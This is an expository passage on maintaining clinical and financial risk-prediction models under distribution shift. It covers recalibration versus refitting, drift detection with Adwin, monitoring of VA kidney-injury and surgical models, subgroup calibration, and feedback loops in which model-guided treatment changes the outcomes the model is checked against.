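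The cause was overfitting. Refitting estimated 15 parameters from about 60 deaths, or four deaths per parameter. If three of the four patients with a rare characteristic die in one quarter, refitting gives that characteristic a large weight, and predictions for the next quarter's patients who have it are far too high. In seven of the 24 quarters, no patient had the large rise in creatinine that the model uses as a warning sign, so the data contained no information about its weight. The refitted models still ranked patients slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.570, so a few extreme predictions probably caused much of the collapse in the slope. Updating only the intercept avoids this problem because it uses all 456 patients to estimate a single number.

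If overfitting was the cause, more data should have helped, and it did. Schnellinger and colleagues repeated the quarterly updates with windows that also included older patients. The table shows the calibration slope for each window:

| Quarters of data | Deaths per refitted parameter | Refitting | Closed testing | Intercept and slope | Intercept only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.021 | 0.118 | 0.771 | 0.758 |
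| 2 | 8 | 0.362 | 0.766 | 0.852 | 0.773 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.532 | 0.572 | 0.914 | 0.802 |
| 8 | 32 | 0.761 | 0.635 | 0.917 | 0.803 |

With eight quarters of data, refitting matched the Brier score of both kinds of recalibration (0.113) but still had a worse slope. Updating only every two years, so that all eight quarters of data were new, worked less well. The refitted model's slope was 0.570, and the recalibrated models fitted worse than with quarterly updates.

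Closed testing should have prevented the overfitting, but its slope was poor whenever it led to refitting. Refitting occurred five times with one quarter of data, never with two quarters, five times with four and four times with eight. A significant test shows that the old weights fit the new patients badly, but there may still be too few deaths to estimate better ones. Vergouwe and colleagues had warned that overfitting could still occur and recommended considering some shrinkage of the new weights.

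With one quarter of data, the procedure also left the model alone in 12 of the 24 quarters, probably in part because the samples were too small to reveal the error. Ebrahim, El-Kotory and Hussein (2026), in *One Goodness-of-Fit Test Is Not Enough*, give the number of patients needed for an 80% chance of detecting an average error of δ:

n ≥ 7.85 · E[p(1 − p)] / δ²

For a fall from 17.8% to 13.2%, n is about 540, more than the number of patients in a single quarter. Closed testing needs even more because it first tests for changes in all the parameters at once.

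An improvement of 0.005 in the Brier score is small. Predicting the same 13.2% risk for every patient would have scored 0.115, better than the original model and only 0.002 worse than the recalibrated ones. These inputs predict death after a transplant poorly, with an AUC of about 0.60, so no recalibration could have improved the score much. Correcting the average prediction still matters for judging transplant programmes. With an average prediction of 17.8%, the original model would have predicted about 1,950 deaths when 1,449 occurred, and a typical programme would have appeared to prevent a quarter of its expected deaths.

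The results also make frequent updating look somewhat better than it would be in practice. The outcome was death within a year, so a hospital could not have finished updating the model on one quarter's patients in time for the next quarter. A live system would have to use outcomes from patients treated at least a year earlier.

A more controlled experiment supports the explanation that refitting failed because there were too few events. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* (Ma, Jia and Zhang, 2026) updated a score built from a 2015 survey of American students for four later surveys, giving every method the same new records. With 250 records (about 19 to 27 reported attempts), refitting lowered the AUC by about 0.04. A new intercept gave better results in all 50 repetitions for every survey. With 1,000 records, the new intercept brought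 calibration close to ideal in 76% to 88% of repetitions, compared with 22% to 70% for refitting. However, the original score's calibration slope was within 0.02 of 1 in every later survey, so refitting had little to correct.

### When treatments change

The lung transplant study had no new treatment that would have required a new input. Tanner, Keogh and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, simulated that situation along with several simpler ones. They used Cox models, which predict how long a patient will survive:

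S(t | x) = exp(−H₀(t) · exp(β₁x₁ + … + βₖxₖ))

S is the probability of surviving to time t, and H₀ is the baseline hazard accumulated by then. Re-estimating H₀ while keeping the β's fixed corresponds to fitting a new intercept.

They also tried Bayesian updating, which starts from the previous weights and adjusts them with new data. In *Dynamic models to predict health outcomes*, Jenkins, Sperrin and colleagues (2018) describe how a forgetting factor controls the influence of earlier data. For instance, dividing the variance of the old estimates by a factor of 0.9 makes it 11% larger, so the new data count for more. Bayesian updating can therefore change individual weights without discarding all the information from earlier patients.

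Every method corrected most of the error when only the event rate changed, though updating made calibration slightly worse when nothing had changed. The methods' results differed more when a new treatment was introduced. In simulations with a new group of patients each month, quarterly refitting and Bayesian updating kept the calibration intercept within 0.02 of zero, while recalibration left it between −0.25 and −0.33. Recalibration could lower the predicted risk for all patients but could not adjust it separately for treated and untreated patients.

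Refitting lost this advantage when some groups were very small. In a version of the simulation where people with an uncommon illness also received the treatment early, refitting was possible in only 5% of the simulated datasets at the first attempt and 32% at the third. Otherwise, the researchers kept the previous model, which was on average less well calibrated than a recalibrated one. Bayesian updating still worked well because it did not have to estimate every weight from the new patients alone.

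Tanner and colleagues applied these methods to the British health records of a million people to predict deaths from COVID-19, and none did best in every period. After recalibration on August to October 2020, when deaths were rare, the model had a calibration intercept of 3.16 for the following winter, which corresponds to more than 20 times as many deaths as it predicted. Refitting on the same months gave an intercept of −0.04. Refitting probably did better because, unlike recalibration, it could add regional infection rates as an input, which let the model respond to the winter wave. But in the next period, the original model without any update had the best intercept.

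### Updating on a schedule or after a warning

When to update a model is partly a separate choice from how to update it. Tanner, Diaz-Ordaz and Keogh (2024), in *Implementation of a dynamic model updating pipeline provides a systematic process*, compared two approaches to updating a model that predicts death or a transplant within five years for British patients with cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that shortens life. The first approach tried several Bayesian updates every year and adopted one if it improved some measure of performance without making another much worse. The second recalibrated or refitted the model only when its performance crossed a set limit or a new input became available.

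The yearly approach changed the model in nine of ten periods and the triggered approach in six. In the four periods when the triggered approach made no change, its model was slightly better calibrated than the yearly approach's model. This is only weak evidence for triggers, because the two approaches also used different updating methods.

Tanner and colleagues report that the C-index, the survival-model equivalent of the AUC, rose by 0.08 over the whole process. This appears to compare the final model on the last patients with the original model on the first ones. Under the yearly approach, the original model scored 0.91 on the last patients and the updated model scored 0.92.

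Neither approach prevented predictions from getting worse late in the study. On the last year's data, the model in use under the yearly approach predicted about 38% too many events, hardly better than the original model's 40%. The triggered approach was tested on slightly different patients, for whom its model predicted 23% too many events and the original model 30%. Because five-year outcomes take so long to observe, even a model updated every year can be well behind current care.

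Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, obtained rather different results outside medicine. They predicted defaults on 1.35 million American consumer loans and followed several policies over nine annual windows, from 2010 to 2018. Their recalibration method was isotonic regression, which fits a rising step-shaped curve from predictions to observed rates. They measured instability by adding the absolute changes in AUC and expected calibration error (ECE) from one year to the next and averaging over the years:

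| Policy | Mean AUC | Mean ECE | Instability | Cost in their units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Update when drift triggers it | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 12 |

Yearly recalibration lowered the average calibration error by about a quarter but made it vary more from year to year. Rahman and Tabassum suggest that such a flexible curve may overreact to short-term noise. But the data average more than 100,000 loans a year, so sampling noise should be modest. It seems at least as likely that each year's curve was accurate for that year but wrong for the next. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in online advertising. Models of whether people click on advertisements underpredicted clicks at the start of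 one test period and overpredicted them three days later, so a correction based on the first day would have made the later error worse.

Yearly retraining worked much better on the loans than quarterly refitting did on the lung transplants. This is probably because the loan model had only ten inputs and each retraining used three years of loans, which included far more defaults than the 60 deaths in three months of transplant data. Unlike recalibration, retraining also improved the ranking of borrowers.

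The triggered policy cost 73% less than yearly retraining, 12 units instead of 45. Rahman and Tabassum set the costs at 5 units for retraining and 1 for recalibration. They describe the policy as using one retraining and two recalibrations, which would cost 7 units, so the 12 probably includes the initial training. The saving is large with any plausible costs, but the policy was less accurate than yearly retraining and removed only about a tenth of the original calibration error. Its lower instability is weak evidence in its favour because the confidence intervals overlap, the researchers chose the trigger levels after seeing all nine years, and a model that was equally bad every year would have an instability of zero.

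Triggers did worse in a test that gave each policy the same maximum number of retrainings. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) reports 3,933 simulations, some of them on loans from the same lender with artificial drift added. For models that stayed fixed between retrainings, a regular schedule gave higher accuracy than triggers after both sudden and gradual changes, by roughly 9 to 16 percentage points on synthetic data. Triggers did better only when the data alternated between two patterns. One kind of trigger used up most of its retrainings on random fluctuations before the real change, and another failed to detect gradual change. Triggered updating therefore depends heavily on how well the live model is monitored.

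### Which update suits which change

Leaving the model alone is the best choice when its errors are too small to affect decisions. In 2021 the adolescent screening score was already well calibrated, and Ma and colleagues found that small updates mainly added random error. Even a scheduled review should therefore be able to end without an update.

A new intercept works best when risk has risen or fallen by a similar factor for everyone, especially if there are only a few dozen recent events. It is of little use for a reward model, because it cancels out when two scores are compared. Adding a slope is worthwhile when predictions are also too extreme or too moderate and the sample is large enough to estimate both numbers. In the lung transplant study, the intercept-and-slope update had the best calibration slope of any strategy when it used a window of four to eight quarters. Such a window is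 risky after a sudden change, because most of its patients come from before the change.

The event rate alone is not enough to determine which update a model needs. Vergouwe and colleagues tested a model that predicts death after brain injury on new patients, 34% of whom died, compared with 24% of the original patients. The calibration intercept was almost zero because the new patients' characteristics accounted for the higher death rate. But the calibration slope was 1.25, and closed testing selected refitting.

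Ebrahim and colleagues' method distinguishes errors in the average, in the slope, in the shape of the curve, and among patients who share the same prediction. Fixing the last kind requires revising the model, because recalibration would still give those patients identical predictions. In simulations with 1,000 patients, the method identified the right repair in 92% of cases when only the average was wrong. When only the slope was wrong, it also wrongly reported an error in the shape of the curve in a third of cases, which could lead an analyst to change more than necessary.

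Refitting is the better choice when individual weights have changed or a new input has become important, if there are enough events. In *Real world deployment of a pancreatic cancer risk model*, refitting on patients from 2018 and 2019 raised the C-index for 2020 by between 0.01 and 0.12 under every method of handling missing data. The lung transplant and brain injury studies suggest that refitting can need many events. With 32 deaths per parameter, it only matched recalibration on the Brier score for transplants. With about 31, it raised the c-statistic for brain injury from 0.84 to 0.85. If the weights have clearly changed but events are scarce, Bayesian updating is a reasonable compromise, though it takes more computation and its first update can make predictions much worse. In the COVID-19 study, the C-index was 0.76 after the first Bayesian update, compared with 0.92 for the original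 model on the same patients.

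## Kidney injury after cardiac catheterisation: updating when monitoring calls for it

Triggered updating gave mixed results for cystic fibrosis and consumer loans, but it worked better than yearly retraining in hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). In cardiac catheterisation, a doctor threads a thin tube through a blood vessel to the heart and usually injects a dye that shows up on X-rays but can damage the kidneys. The VA had a model of each patient's risk of acute kidney injury after the procedure, and could use it to judge whether a region had more injuries than its patients' condition would explain.

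Davis, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Maintaining a National Acute Kidney Injury Risk Prediction Model*, followed this model for the six years after its development, over 90,295 procedures from 2013 to 2019. They compared three strategies:

| Strategy | Updates made | Observed ÷ predicted injuries (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | none | 0.75 (0.74–0.77) |
| Retrain every year | 5 retrainings | 0.94 (0.92–0.96) |
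| Update when monitoring finds worse calibration | 1 retraining, 2 recalibrations | 1.01 (0.99–1.03) |

The original model predicted a third more injuries than occurred. Models retrained yearly still predicted about 6% too many, perhaps because the injury rate was falling and each model predicted the previous year's rate. Monitoring allowed an update as soon as the error grew. But the two strategies also differed in the kind of update and the data used for it, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered. The ratio between predicted and actual injuries could also be close to 1 over six years even if a model predicted somewhat too many in one period and too few in another.

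The error in the original model mattered because it made the VA's regions look better than they were. Most of the 18 regions appeared to have fewer injuries than predicted. With either form of updating, 16 regions performed as expected and two did increasingly badly. The original model did not show this because a region's injury rate had to be a third above the national average for similar patients before the region looked worse than predicted. Both forms of updating gave the same counts, so the monitored model's better calibration seems to have made little difference to these judgements. Its practical advantage was that it took less work than yearly retraining.

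Updating a model used in this way also changes what the comparison means. If care had improved across the country since 2013, the original ratio of 0.75 would partly reflect that improvement, and an updated model would hide it by using the current national average as the baseline. It would hide a general decline in the same way. A health system that wants to track its own progress should therefore keep a frozen copy of the old model alongside the updated one.

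Davis's team has also used its monitoring methods outside retrospective studies. Vanderbilt University Medical Center reported in *Machine learning aids injury prevention in cardiac cath labs* (2023) that the team maintained the models during a trial at several catheterisation centres. The trial began just before the COVID-19 pandemic caused large shifts in the data.

### A calibration curve that moves

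The monitoring system comes from Davis's dissertation, *Stabilizing Calibration of Clinical Prediction Models in Non-Stationary Environments*, which argues that fixed update schedules fail because models respond differently to the same changes in patients and care. The system instead combines a calibration curve that is kept current, an alarm, and a test for choosing the update.

An analyst normally fits a calibration curve to a large batch of patients at once. The dynamic version changes slightly after every outcome. In its simplest form, the curve is

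logit c(p) = θ₀ + θ₁ · logit p

where c(p) is the current estimate of how often the event occurs among patients with prediction p. When a patient's outcome y arrives (1 for an event, 0 for none), online gradient descent moves both parameters a small step in the direction that makes this outcome more probable:

θ₀ ← θ₀ − η · (c(p) − y)

θ₁ ← θ₁ − η · (c(p) − y) · logit p

Here η is the step size. Suppose it is 0.01, the curve currently matches the predictions exactly, and a patient has a predicted risk of 10%. The curve's value at 10% falls to about 9.95% if the patient has no kidney injury and rises to about 10.5% if the patient has one. If one in ten such patients has an injury, the nine small falls and one larger rise roughly cancel, so the curve stays about where it is. If one in twenty does, the falls add up to about twice the rise, so the curve's value at 10% falls towards 5%. Davis's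 system uses a method called Adam to adjust the size of these steps as data accumulate.

The system then measures each patient's calibration error as the distance between the prediction and the curve, |p − c(p)|. The distance between the prediction and the patient's actual outcome would be much noisier. Even when a prediction of 10% is perfectly calibrated, that distance is 0.10 for nine patients in ten and 0.90 for the tenth.

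### The alarm and its window

The alarm uses an algorithm called Adwin, short for adaptive windowing, which keeps a list of recent errors whose length can change. It repeats these steps as new errors arrive:

1. Add the newest error to the window.
2. Cut the window at different points, and at each cut compare the average error before it with the average after it.
3. If the later average is higher by more than a threshold, raise an alarm and discard everything before the cut.
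4. Otherwise keep the whole window and let it grow.

As documented in scikit-multiflow's *skmultiflow.drift_detection.ADWIN*, the standard algorithm reacts to a difference in either direction. Davis's version raises an alarm only when errors have increased, because a model whose calibration has improved doesn't need repair.

After an alarm, the window keeps only patients treated since the apparent change, and the analyst uses them to fit the update. This avoids the main risk of the long fixed windows in the lung transplant study, which was that they would adapt slowly to a sudden change. Davis and colleagues tested the detector on simulated data and real clinical records and found that it detected calibration drift accurately. In the simulations, the windows contained mostly patients from after the drift began.

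Fixed windows can also work when change is fast and patients are plentiful. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes models for COVID-19 patients admitted to hospital in New York City. The researchers checked calibration on the latest 2,000 patients, moved the window forward 500 patients at a time, and updated a model when its error crossed a limit. All three kinds of model stayed well calibrated through the later waves and outperformed their original versions. But this method requires choosing both numbers in advance, and the right choices depend on how quickly the disease and its treatment change.

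Adwin needs a choice too, because its threshold determines how much evidence is enough for an alarm. A common form of the threshold is

√((2/m) · σ² · ln(2/δ′)) + (2/(3m)) · ln(2/δ′), with 1/m = 1/n₁ + 1/n₂

The cut leaves n₁ patients before it and n₂ after it, σ² is the variance of the errors, and δ′ sets the tolerated chance of a false alarm at one cut. If the errors have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the average error has to rise by at least this much to raise an alarm:

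| Patients on each side of the cut | δ′ = 1 in 10,000 | δ′ = 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.7 points | 2.4 points |
| 10,000 | 0.26 points | 0.35 points |

The number of patients matters far more than the strictness of the setting. The VA's data average about 15,000 catheterisations a year, so accumulating 1,000 patients takes less than four weeks nationally and about 14 months in an average region.

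The false-alarm rate given by the formula is only approximate here, because the formula assumes independent observations. Successive errors come from nearly the same curve, so they tend to be similar. A hospital would do better to choose the setting by running the detector on simulated or historical data, or to use a test whose error rate remains valid under continuous checking.

### Choosing the smallest sufficient update

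An alarm shows that calibration has worsened but not how much of the model to change. The closed testing procedure for the prostate cancer model answered that question by comparing the likelihoods of regressions with more and fewer re-estimated parameters. That comparison doesn't carry over to a random forest, which has no short list of weights to count. Davis and colleagues therefore developed a nonparametric test, which needs only predictions and outcomes and works with any kind of model. In outline, it goes as follows:

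1. Draw a random sample, with replacement, from the patients in the update window.
2. Fit every candidate update to that sample, from a new intercept to a full refit.
3. Score each version's predictions for the patients whom the draw left out, along with those of the unchanged model.
4. Repeat this many times to find out how much the scores vary by chance.
5. Choose the simplest option whose score is not significantly worse than the best one.

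The third step guards against the overfitting that made closed testing perform badly on the lung transplant data, because an overfitted model predicts poorly for the patients left out.

In simulations, the test usually recommended no update when nothing had changed, a new intercept when the event rate changed, and refitting when the relation between inputs and outcome changed. Calibration after the recommended updates was at least as good as after more complicated ones. On veterans' hospital records, however, small update windows led the test to recommend simpler updates than would have worked best on later patients.

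This weakness matters more when the test is combined with the alarm. An earlier alarm leaves fewer patients in the window, which makes the test more likely to choose a new intercept when the model needs new weights. The calibration error may then grow again and cause a second alarm. Making a small correction early and a larger one later could still be better than waiting for enough data to refit, but a small first update does not prove that the underlying problem was small.

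Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Prediction Model Performance Updating Protocols*, applied the test to models of death within 30 days of hospital admission. The models were an ordinary logistic regression, a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, a random forest and a neural network. The study compared test-guided updating with no updating and with a full annual refit. The test mostly recommended occasional recalibration, and models updated this way were better calibrated than under either alternative. The four models needed updates at different times and of different sizes, even though they predicted the same outcome, which supports Davis's argument against giving every model the same schedule.

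It is less clear how much of the benefit came from the test. Neither this study nor the catheterisation study included yearly recalibration for comparison, although simple recalibration on a schedule had done better than closed testing on the lung transplant patients. Part of the advantage over yearly refitting may come from recalibrating more and refitting less.

### Ten years of operations

Davis, Dorn and colleagues' *Emerging algorithmic bias* (2025) reports the longest trial of the complete system, covering 1.74 million operations at VA hospitals. The researchers trained random forests on operations from 2013 to predict three outcomes within 30 days, then monitored the models until 2023. The system could leave a model unchanged, adjust its intercept, adjust both its intercept and slope, or fit a flexible curve, but it could not refit the model itself.

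| Outcome | Rate in 2014–2023 | Recalibrations |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.0% | 2 (2014 and 2018) |
| Pneumonia | 2.3% | 4 (2014, 2016 and twice in 2020) |
| Unplanned readmission | 8.5% | 6 (twice in 2014, 2017, 2018 and twice in 2020) |

Every model needed an update in its first year. The pneumonia model may have needed one because of an error present from the start, since it already predicted about 8% too many cases on test patients from 2013.

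Readmission, the most common outcome, led to the most updates. Its rate also changed the most, falling from 9.3% of operations in 2013 to 7.3% in 2023, so more updates were to be expected. But a detector that measures error in percentage points is less sensitive to rare events. If every prediction is a fifth too high, the average error is about 1.7 points for readmission and only 0.2 points for death. Errors also vary less for rare outcomes, which lowers the alarm threshold, but the second term of the formula does not shrink with the variance. A model of a rare and serious event may therefore go uncorrected the longest.

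Updating kept all three models calibrated, but it restored the accuracy of yes-or-no classifications only for readmission, not for death or pneumonia. Davis and colleagues classified patients with a predicted risk above 8.8% as likely to be readmitted. As the original model's predictions became too high, more patients exceeded that threshold, and the model identified more of those who were later readmitted. Recalibration lowered the predictions, and sensitivity, the share of readmitted patients the model identified, fell below its initial level.

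After the repair, a hospital that offered extra follow-up to everyone above 8.8% would therefore have helped fewer of the patients who needed it, but would have spent less on those who did not. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad it is to miss a patient who needs follow-up compared with giving it to one who does not. The researchers chose 8.8% to maximize the average of sensitivity and specificity, without weighing those two mistakes against each other. Anyone who recalibrates a model in use should check whether staff rely on a threshold that worked only because the probabilities were wrong.

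### Groups too small to raise an alarm

The system monitored and updated each surgical model for the whole population, but Davis and colleagues also measured performance by self-reported race and sex. The pneumonia model's accuracy fell for both Black and White patients, but faster for Black patients. Updating improved accuracy in both groups but did not close the gap between them. A single recalibration curve for all patients cannot correct errors that differ between groups at the same predicted risk.

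The size of the calibration gap between groups can also be misleading. The pneumonia model's calibration worsened for men and stayed stable for women, so the gap narrowed. Updating then improved calibration more for men, who had ten times as many operations, and left a larger gap than the original model had in later years. The researchers count the narrowing as improved fairness, but women gained nothing from men receiving worse predictions. Tracking whether calibration is good enough within each group would be more useful, with the gap as a secondary measure.

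A drift that affects only a small group may not trigger an alarm. Suppose a tenth of patients are women and their risk rises until the model's predictions for them are 2 points too low, while its predictions for men remain correct. The average error over all patients is about 0.2 points, which is below the 0.26-point threshold in the earlier example with 10,000 patients on each side of the change. A separate detector for women would have only 1,000 patients on each side, but the full 2-point error would exceed its threshold of 1.7 points. If men's risk fell slightly at the same time, the pooled error could be close to zero.

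Separate detectors are feasible for women in a national system that recorded more than 14,000 operations on women a year. They are much less useful for smaller groups. Native American and Alaskan Native patients had fewer than 1,200 operations a year, and at the overall death rate only about a dozen would die within 30 days. For this reason, Davis and colleagues could not examine racial groups other than Black and White patients. Each extra detector also adds false alarms, so a hospital that watches 20 groups with the same setting will get many more than one that watches only the population as a whole.

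### Late outcomes, false alarms and constant errors

The detector can react only once outcomes are known. For deaths within 30 days, the newest usable patient had surgery a month ago, and the curve then needs more patients before it moves far enough to raise an alarm. The safe rule is to wait the full 30 days for every patient. Adding each outcome as soon as the hospital learns it would shorten the delay, but deaths would enter the data sooner than survivals, which are known only on day 30. Early results would then contain too many deaths and could cause a false alarm.

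*Online Probability Recalibration for Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* studies how to correct predictions of death in intensive care when outcomes arrive late. The method keeps the original predictor fixed and recalibrates its predictions using a limited store of recent patients whose outcomes are known.

*The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) raises a more basic objection to comparing windows, arguing that detecting drift in this way is ill-posed. Small windows react quickly but fluctuate, while large ones are stable but slow, so whether drift is detected depends partly on how the data are divided. Adwin reduces this dependence by trying many cuts, but setting its threshold still means choosing between false alarms and late ones. The objection matters less to a hospital than to a theorist, because the hospital needs to know only whether its predictions are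 now wrong enough to correct. It can check that on later patients without establishing when the world changed.

False alarms also do fairly little harm in Davis's system, because the updating test can still show that the model should be left alone. There is no such second check when the detector misses a drift. This favours a sensitive setting, as long as staff have time to investigate the alarms and the test doesn't run so often that it eventually recommends an update by chance.

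Even a sensitive detector can miss an error that never changes, because it compares recent errors with earlier ones. EuroSCORE II overestimated deaths in Dutch heart centres throughout the seven years of records. If a centre had fitted the starting curve to its own first patients, the error would have been large from the beginning and stayed about the same, so the detector might not have raised an alarm. Catching such an error requires periodically checking the gap between predicted and observed events against a fixed standard, even when the detector has raised no alarm.

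## Intensive care: predictions that change the outcomes they are checked against

The monitoring system for the veterans' kidney model compares predictions with outcomes and treats a growing gap as a fault in the model. That makes sense if the outcomes would have been the same without the model. In intensive care they often would not, because doctors may act on a prediction within hours, and their actions can decide whether the patient lives. This creates a feedback loop, in which the model affects the data that analysts use to check and update it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives an example from lending, where a bank charges more interest to applicants with a high predicted risk of default, which can make it harder for them to repay. A chatbot can similarly influence the approval or the preferences that its developer measures.

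*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes two loops with opposite effects. A prediction is self-fulfilling when it leads doctors to act in a way that makes it come true, and self-defeating when it leads them to prevent the predicted event.

### Self-fulfilling predictions

Their example of a self-fulfilling prediction involves ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body when the lungs fail. The treatment is demanding and has serious complications, so a hospital might offer it only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. Suppose a model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance of survival for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. From 2020 to 2025 the hospital refuses them ECMO, and they die. After retraining on those years, the model predicts a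 0% chance for such patients, and the hospital keeps refusing them ECMO. If ECMO has since improved, the records cannot show it, because none of these patients received it.

An analyst could notice before the retraining that fewer patients were surviving than predicted. But if a hospital has only 20 such patients, there is a 15% chance that none survives even if the true survival rate is 9%. An analyst who did notice the gap would normally lower the prediction, which is the wrong response here.

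The ECMO case is hypothetical, but Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, looked for evidence of a similar process in doctors' judgements. Of the 2,391 patients they studied, all comatose after a cardiac arrest, 1,431 died after doctors withdrew life support, or from organ failure or another arrest when doctors might have limited treatment, so nobody knows how many could have recovered. Small groups drawn from 38 specialists reviewed each case and estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if full treatment had continued. At least one specialist put that chance at 1% or more in 63.8% of cases, and at 10% or more in 14.2%. In 15.9% of cases, every specialist in the group put it at 1% or more.

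These estimates are opinions about what might have happened, and their median was below 1%, so the number of lost recoveries may be small. But a model trained on the records would count all 1,431 patients as certain deaths. If 5% of them could have recovered, the whole group's recovery rate would have been 29% instead of 26%. Much of that error would probably affect patients with predictions near zero, for whom the difference between 0% and 5% could decide whether treatment continues.

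Evidence from patients whose treatment continued is more reassuring. In *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) followed 101 patients in Germany who were still comatose three days after cardiac arrest and whose doctors did not withdraw life support in the first four weeks. Single warning signs were sometimes wrong. Of the 29 patients tested in the first week who later did well, 5 had no pupil or corneal reflexes. But nobody with two or more unfavourable signs within 14 days had a good outcome a year later. Only 33 patients had a good outcome, so the true rate of such errors could still be around 9%. The results support waiting and combining several tests before withdrawing treatment, but they cannot validate a model that uses other inputs or predicts earlier.

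### Self-defeating predictions

In Balcarcel and colleagues' other example, a model predicts that a patient with sepsis is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, which may prevent it. Suppose 100 patients each have a 40% risk without this early treatment, an alarm sounds above 30%, and treatment halves the risk. Only 20 patients then develop low blood pressure, so the model appears to predict twice as many events as occur.

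The usual repair, a new intercept, turns 40% into 20%. The alarm no longer sounds for similar patients, doctors stop treating them early, and 40 in every 100 have the event again. If the analysts recalibrate after every period, this is what happens:

| Period | Predicted risk | Alarm | Events per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | none | no | 40 |
| 1 | 40% | yes | 20 |
| 2 | 20% | no | 40 |
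| 3 | 40% | yes | 20 |

Each update fits the period it came from but is wrong for the next one. Over many periods, the ward averages 30 events per 100 patients, compared with 20 if the analysts had kept the original model.

Both 40% and 20% are correct, because the risk is 40% under usual care and 20% on a ward where doctors respond to the alarm. A doctor deciding whether to treat needs the risk under usual care. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) gives the example of a sepsis warning system that predicts the chance of septic shock if the patient receives only standard care. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) argues that hospitals must define what they monitor in such causal terms, because the definition determines which data they can use and what they have to assume.

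The problem also affects risk scores. In *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) point out that a version of EuroSCORE II fitted to recent patients would estimate their risk after doctors had already seen the old score and perhaps acted on it.

### Harm that accuracy measures miss

AUC barely changed in the earlier cases of calibration drift, but it can change a good deal when a model changes treatment, and a rise may be a sign of harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows this with an example of radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer.

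This example uses invented numbers. A hospital gives radiotherapy to 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing tumours. Six months later, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second are alive, so a model that predicted 60% and 40% is perfectly calibrated. To spare patients needless side effects, the hospital stops treating anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 50%. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, and without it only 20 of 100 such patients survive. The policy causes 20 more deaths, yet the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart.

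The opposite happens with the sepsis alarm. If the ward also has 100 patients with a 10% risk, who never trigger it, its AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60 once doctors start preventing events in the high-risk group. A manager who compared only the AUCs would keep the harmful model and might withdraw the useful one.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUC means in each situation:

| Treatment before the model | Treatment with the model | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
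|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Patients at high risk | Harm | Benefit |
| Everybody | Patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| Nobody | Patients with a good prognosis | Benefit | Harm |
| Everybody | Patients with a good prognosis | Harm | Benefit |

These rules hold in a very simple setting, with one yes-or-no characteristic and no other change in the patients. Real hospitals rarely treated every patient or none before they had a model, so the table is more useful as a warning than as a test.

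A calibration check would have exposed the harm in the radiotherapy example, since the model predicted 40% survival for a group in which 20% survived. Recalibrating the model to 20% would hide that harm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, it has not improved any patient's outcome, because for every group of patients, either the treatment stayed the same or the change made no difference. This result also assumes that nothing else changes. On a real ward, risk could rise for unrelated reasons and cancel out the effect of better treatment, leaving a useful model looking calibrated.

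### Repeated updating

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) analyses what happens when a hospital keeps replacing a risk score with one fitted to the latest outcomes. It assumes that each new score fits its data perfectly, that the underlying risks stay the same, and that a higher score leads to more treatment. Under these assumptions, there is one value at which the score correctly predicts the risk that remains after doctors have acted on it. Successive updates settle at that value if doctors respond mildly to changes in the score, but swing between two values if they respond strongly, as in the sepsis example.

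Even a score that settles can leave patients worse off. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, imagine a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment. Suppose that doctors choose the intensity of treatment in proportion to the score:

risk after treatment = 0.50 − 0.40 · score

The original score of 50% leads to treatment that lowers the patient's risk to 30%. Successive updates change the score to 30%, 38% and 35%, and it settles at about 36%. The score is then perfectly calibrated, but the patient's risk is about 6 percentage points higher than it was with the original score, because a lower score leads to milder treatment.

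Refitting has the same weakness. Liley and colleagues describe a drug that raises the risk of emergency admission. When a model gives patients on the drug high risk scores, doctors take them off it. If analysts then fit a new model to the original prescriptions and the later outcomes, it will underestimate the drug's risk.

Researchers at Mount Sinai and the University of Michigan simulated these effects with records of 130,000 critical care admissions, using models that predicted death or acute kidney injury within five days. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that after one retraining, a mortality model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged. A new mortality model lost 8% to 15% if the hospital had already been using a kidney injury model. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive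 AI in the Health Care Setting?* explains that preventing one complication can also prevent a later death, which changes the relation the new model has to learn. When both models ran at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

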